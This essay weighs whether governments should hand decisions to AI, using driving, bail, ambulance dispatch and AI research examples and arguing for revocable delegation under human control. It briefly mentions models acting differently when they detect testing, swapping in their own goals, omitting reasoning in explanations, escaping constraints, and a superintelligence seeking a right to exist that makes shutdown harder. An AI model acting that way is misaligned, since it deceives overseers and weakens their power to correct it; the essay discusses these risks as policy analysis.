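Suppose a government wants to let AI handle grave international crises and will accept at most a 1% chance of disaster in each. To be confident that the AI met this limit, the government would need to see it handle about 300 crises without a disaster. If a grave crisis occurred every five years, this would take 1,500 years. Simulations could supply more trials, but nobody would know whether a real enemy would react as the simulated one did, and the model might behave differently if it detected that it was being tested.

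The harm from one error is also much smaller on the road. A bad turn can kill a few people. A fault in software that every car shares could kill many more, but the company could still take the fleet off the road that night and go back to human drivers. A country that lost a war because of its AI's strategy could not reverse the loss.

Governing also differs from driving in a way that more testing could not fix. Almost everybody agrees that a good car journey reaches the passenger's destination without hurting anyone, whereas people disagree about what a government should aim for. A treasury could measure how well an AI predicts tax revenue, but no safety record can establish how much a country should take from the rich to care for the old. Even a perfect self-driving car leaves the choice of destination to the passenger, so the comparison supports letting AI work out how to reach goals while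 people keep control of what those goals are.

The argument for delegation is therefore strong for tasks that resemble driving, as reading scans and routing aircraft may well do. It is much weaker for the decisions that supporters of a general handover most want to hand over to AI.

### Reasons for keeping final control

The most common reason for keeping final control is that people need to correct the AI's mistakes. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) rely mainly on this reason in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. They oppose only autonomous AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Their 12 arguments include that a system could replace the goal people gave it with a harmful one, and that some models leave things out when they explain their reasoning. The main fear expressed in the *Qiushi* essay of November 2026, that AI would escape human constraints,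 is a form of the same concern.

This reason would be much weaker if AI became reliably better than people and well aligned. Human reviewers of a very accurate system can add more errors than they remove. Adewumi and colleagues reject any date after which AI could become fully autonomous, because some of their arguments have no time limit. But most of their 12 arguments, including those about bias and deception, concern faults that better engineering might remove. The remaining reason for human control would be insurance, in case people were wrong to think the system was aligned.

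Accountability would survive better if humans kept final control. In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. He wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. Even a nearly perfect system would sometimes send the wrong person to prison, and that person's family would want somebody to answer for it. A minister could answer for the mistake without having approved each case, but without the power to stop the system, they would be taking the blame for something outside their control.

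Others object that nobody has agreed to a handover. Teslo asks what role the consent of most of humanity plays. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects to the whole attempt to build machines that replace people, writing that "no one voted for this". In his view, Amodei cannot consistently take part in that attempt and praise democratic control. Amodei himself opposes AI government on grounds of legitimacy, so he and Lovely disagree more about what requires consent than about whether consent matters.

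Good results would not make an AI's rule legitimate, just as they do not make a kind and competent dictator's rule legitimate. A vote could give it some legitimacy. If a parliament passed a law asking an AI to set interest rates and kept the power to repeal it, the arrangement would be hard to call undemocratic. A vote to hand over all authority permanently would be different, because it would bind people who were too young to take part or not yet born. Concern for legitimacy is therefore a stronger reason to keep a right to repeal than to ban delegation.

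The reason Kulveit and colleagues stress most is bargaining power, which they expect people to lose once institutions no longer need them. Better alignment would help only if the systems served everyone and not just their owners. Even then, people would depend entirely on the systems continuing to do so, with no way to enforce it.

Some people also value self-rule for its own sake, even when it leads to worse results. Amodei wrote that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. Altman said that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant people losing their voice in the future. In *The choice before us*, the final chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) warns that even in the best case machines would "decide for us" and people would become like spoiled children. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, gave a religious reason,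 telling Axios that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to robots.

The wish for self-rule would remain a reason for human control however good AI became, because it does not depend on AI making mistakes. Many colonised peoples wanted independence without first proving that they would run the railways better. But this wish may not justify never handing final decisions to AI. Almost everyone would accept self-rule if it caused one extra death a century, but few would if it killed half the population. The wish also belongs to a nation as a group, so it gives nobody the right to make a patient accept a worse human surgeon or to keep dangerous human drivers on the road.

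Even if an AI were well aligned and reliably made better decisions than people, accountability, legitimacy and self-rule would largely remain reasons for final human control. So would bargaining power, unless the AI served everyone. These reasons require that people set the AI's aims and can take back its authority, but not that a person approve every decision.

### Limits by domain

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is one way to allow some delegation and forbid the rest. It works well for cars, but a government's work also consists of tasks. Software might assess a tax return, decide which restaurants to inspect and recommend bail for a suspect. A country that delegated all such tasks would have handed over much of its government, even though each task has a beginning and an end.

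Bail decisions also show why testing an AI many times is not enough. A court could test the software on 100,000 past cases and learn how well it predicts who will commit another crime, but the court would not learn how many harmless people to lock up to prevent one assault. Under a sensible limit, the software would make the prediction, elected lawmakers would set the threshold, and a judge would keep the power to release someone.

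The distinction is hardest to maintain in AI research. Amodei lists writing software as a task, but whoever writes the software for the next AI model helps shape a system that will make many later decisions. He accepts that this may need limits and does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not say where the limit should be. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic, in a filing for its stock market listing, said Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. People can still direct and check that work, but they already do only a small share of it themselves. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have automated.

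### Waiting until AI has earned trust

Another possibility is to postpone delegation. Aguirre wants hard global limits that would keep AI's general capability at roughly the human level. He would allow going further later, with strong safety guarantees and after a meaningful global dialogue. He denies that superintelligence is inevitable, calling the idea "a choice masquerading as fate". Ball objects to the idea that machines must displace people, but he works for one of the companies that Aguirre wants to stop from building superintelligence.

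Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a weaker form of postponement on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Downes (2026), writing under the same title, quotes its two principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

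He is right about the first principle, because a limit that can always move may never stop anyone. The second could have force if an outside body set the thresholds and could refuse permission. The statement proposes to track progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may indicate how capable a model is, but not whether it deserves trust.

Amodei's plan for legislation, published the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Three months would be long enough to find many ordinary faults but, as the example of the 300 crises shows, far too short to build up a record of rare and disastrous ones. A waiting period also achieves little unless somebody has decided in advance which results would end it and which would extend it.

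### Delegation that people can take back

Revocable delegation is the most attractive compromise, because people would get most of the benefit and could change their minds. It also satisfies the strongest reasons for final control. But the right to take a decision back can remain in law long after people have lost the practical ability to use it.

Suppose a city lets AI dispatch its ambulances, and this saves 100 lives a year. The city can cancel the contract at a month's notice. Ten years later, all the human dispatchers have retired. Then a change to the software makes it worse than trained dispatchers would be, so 30 more people die each year, and the supplier cannot repair it. If the city went back to human dispatch, an extra 200 people would die while the new staff learned the job. It would take almost seven years for the lives saved to make up for those deaths. A mayor who faces an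 election in four years would probably keep the software, even though the contract would still let her cancel.

The city could have avoided this by leaving one call in twenty to human dispatchers. About five more people would have died each year, or 50 over the ten years, because people were worse at the job than the software when it worked properly. But the city would have kept experienced staff who could train others. If that reduced the deaths caused by going back to human dispatchers from 200 to 40, the lives saved by going back would make up for those deaths in 16 months. Supporters of final control seldom mention that keeping humans in practice can cause deaths, but the driving argument is correct that it can. Whether 50 deaths are too many depends on how likely the software is to fail and how bad the failure could be.

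Competition can make delegation hard to reverse even where people still have the skills to make the decisions themselves. A company that took its decisions back from AI might lose customers to one that did not, and an army that did the same might fear losing a war. Amodei told CBS in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. By the same logic, neither side could safely give them up afterwards unless both did so together and each could check that the other had complied.

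People must also be able to tell when to take a decision back. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Voters could then keep all their legal powers without knowing when to use them. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that trustworthy AI could help people stay in control by monitoring other AI. But he thinks this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and he knows of no good way to set one.

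Zeng and colleagues expect a superintelligence to request a legal right to exist, and granting it would make the system harder to switch off. Even without such a right, a city that asked its dispatch software whether to renew the contract would be relying on the system it was reviewing. The city would do better to get its figures from the hospitals, and to have people run the whole service for one day every few months while enough of them still knew how.
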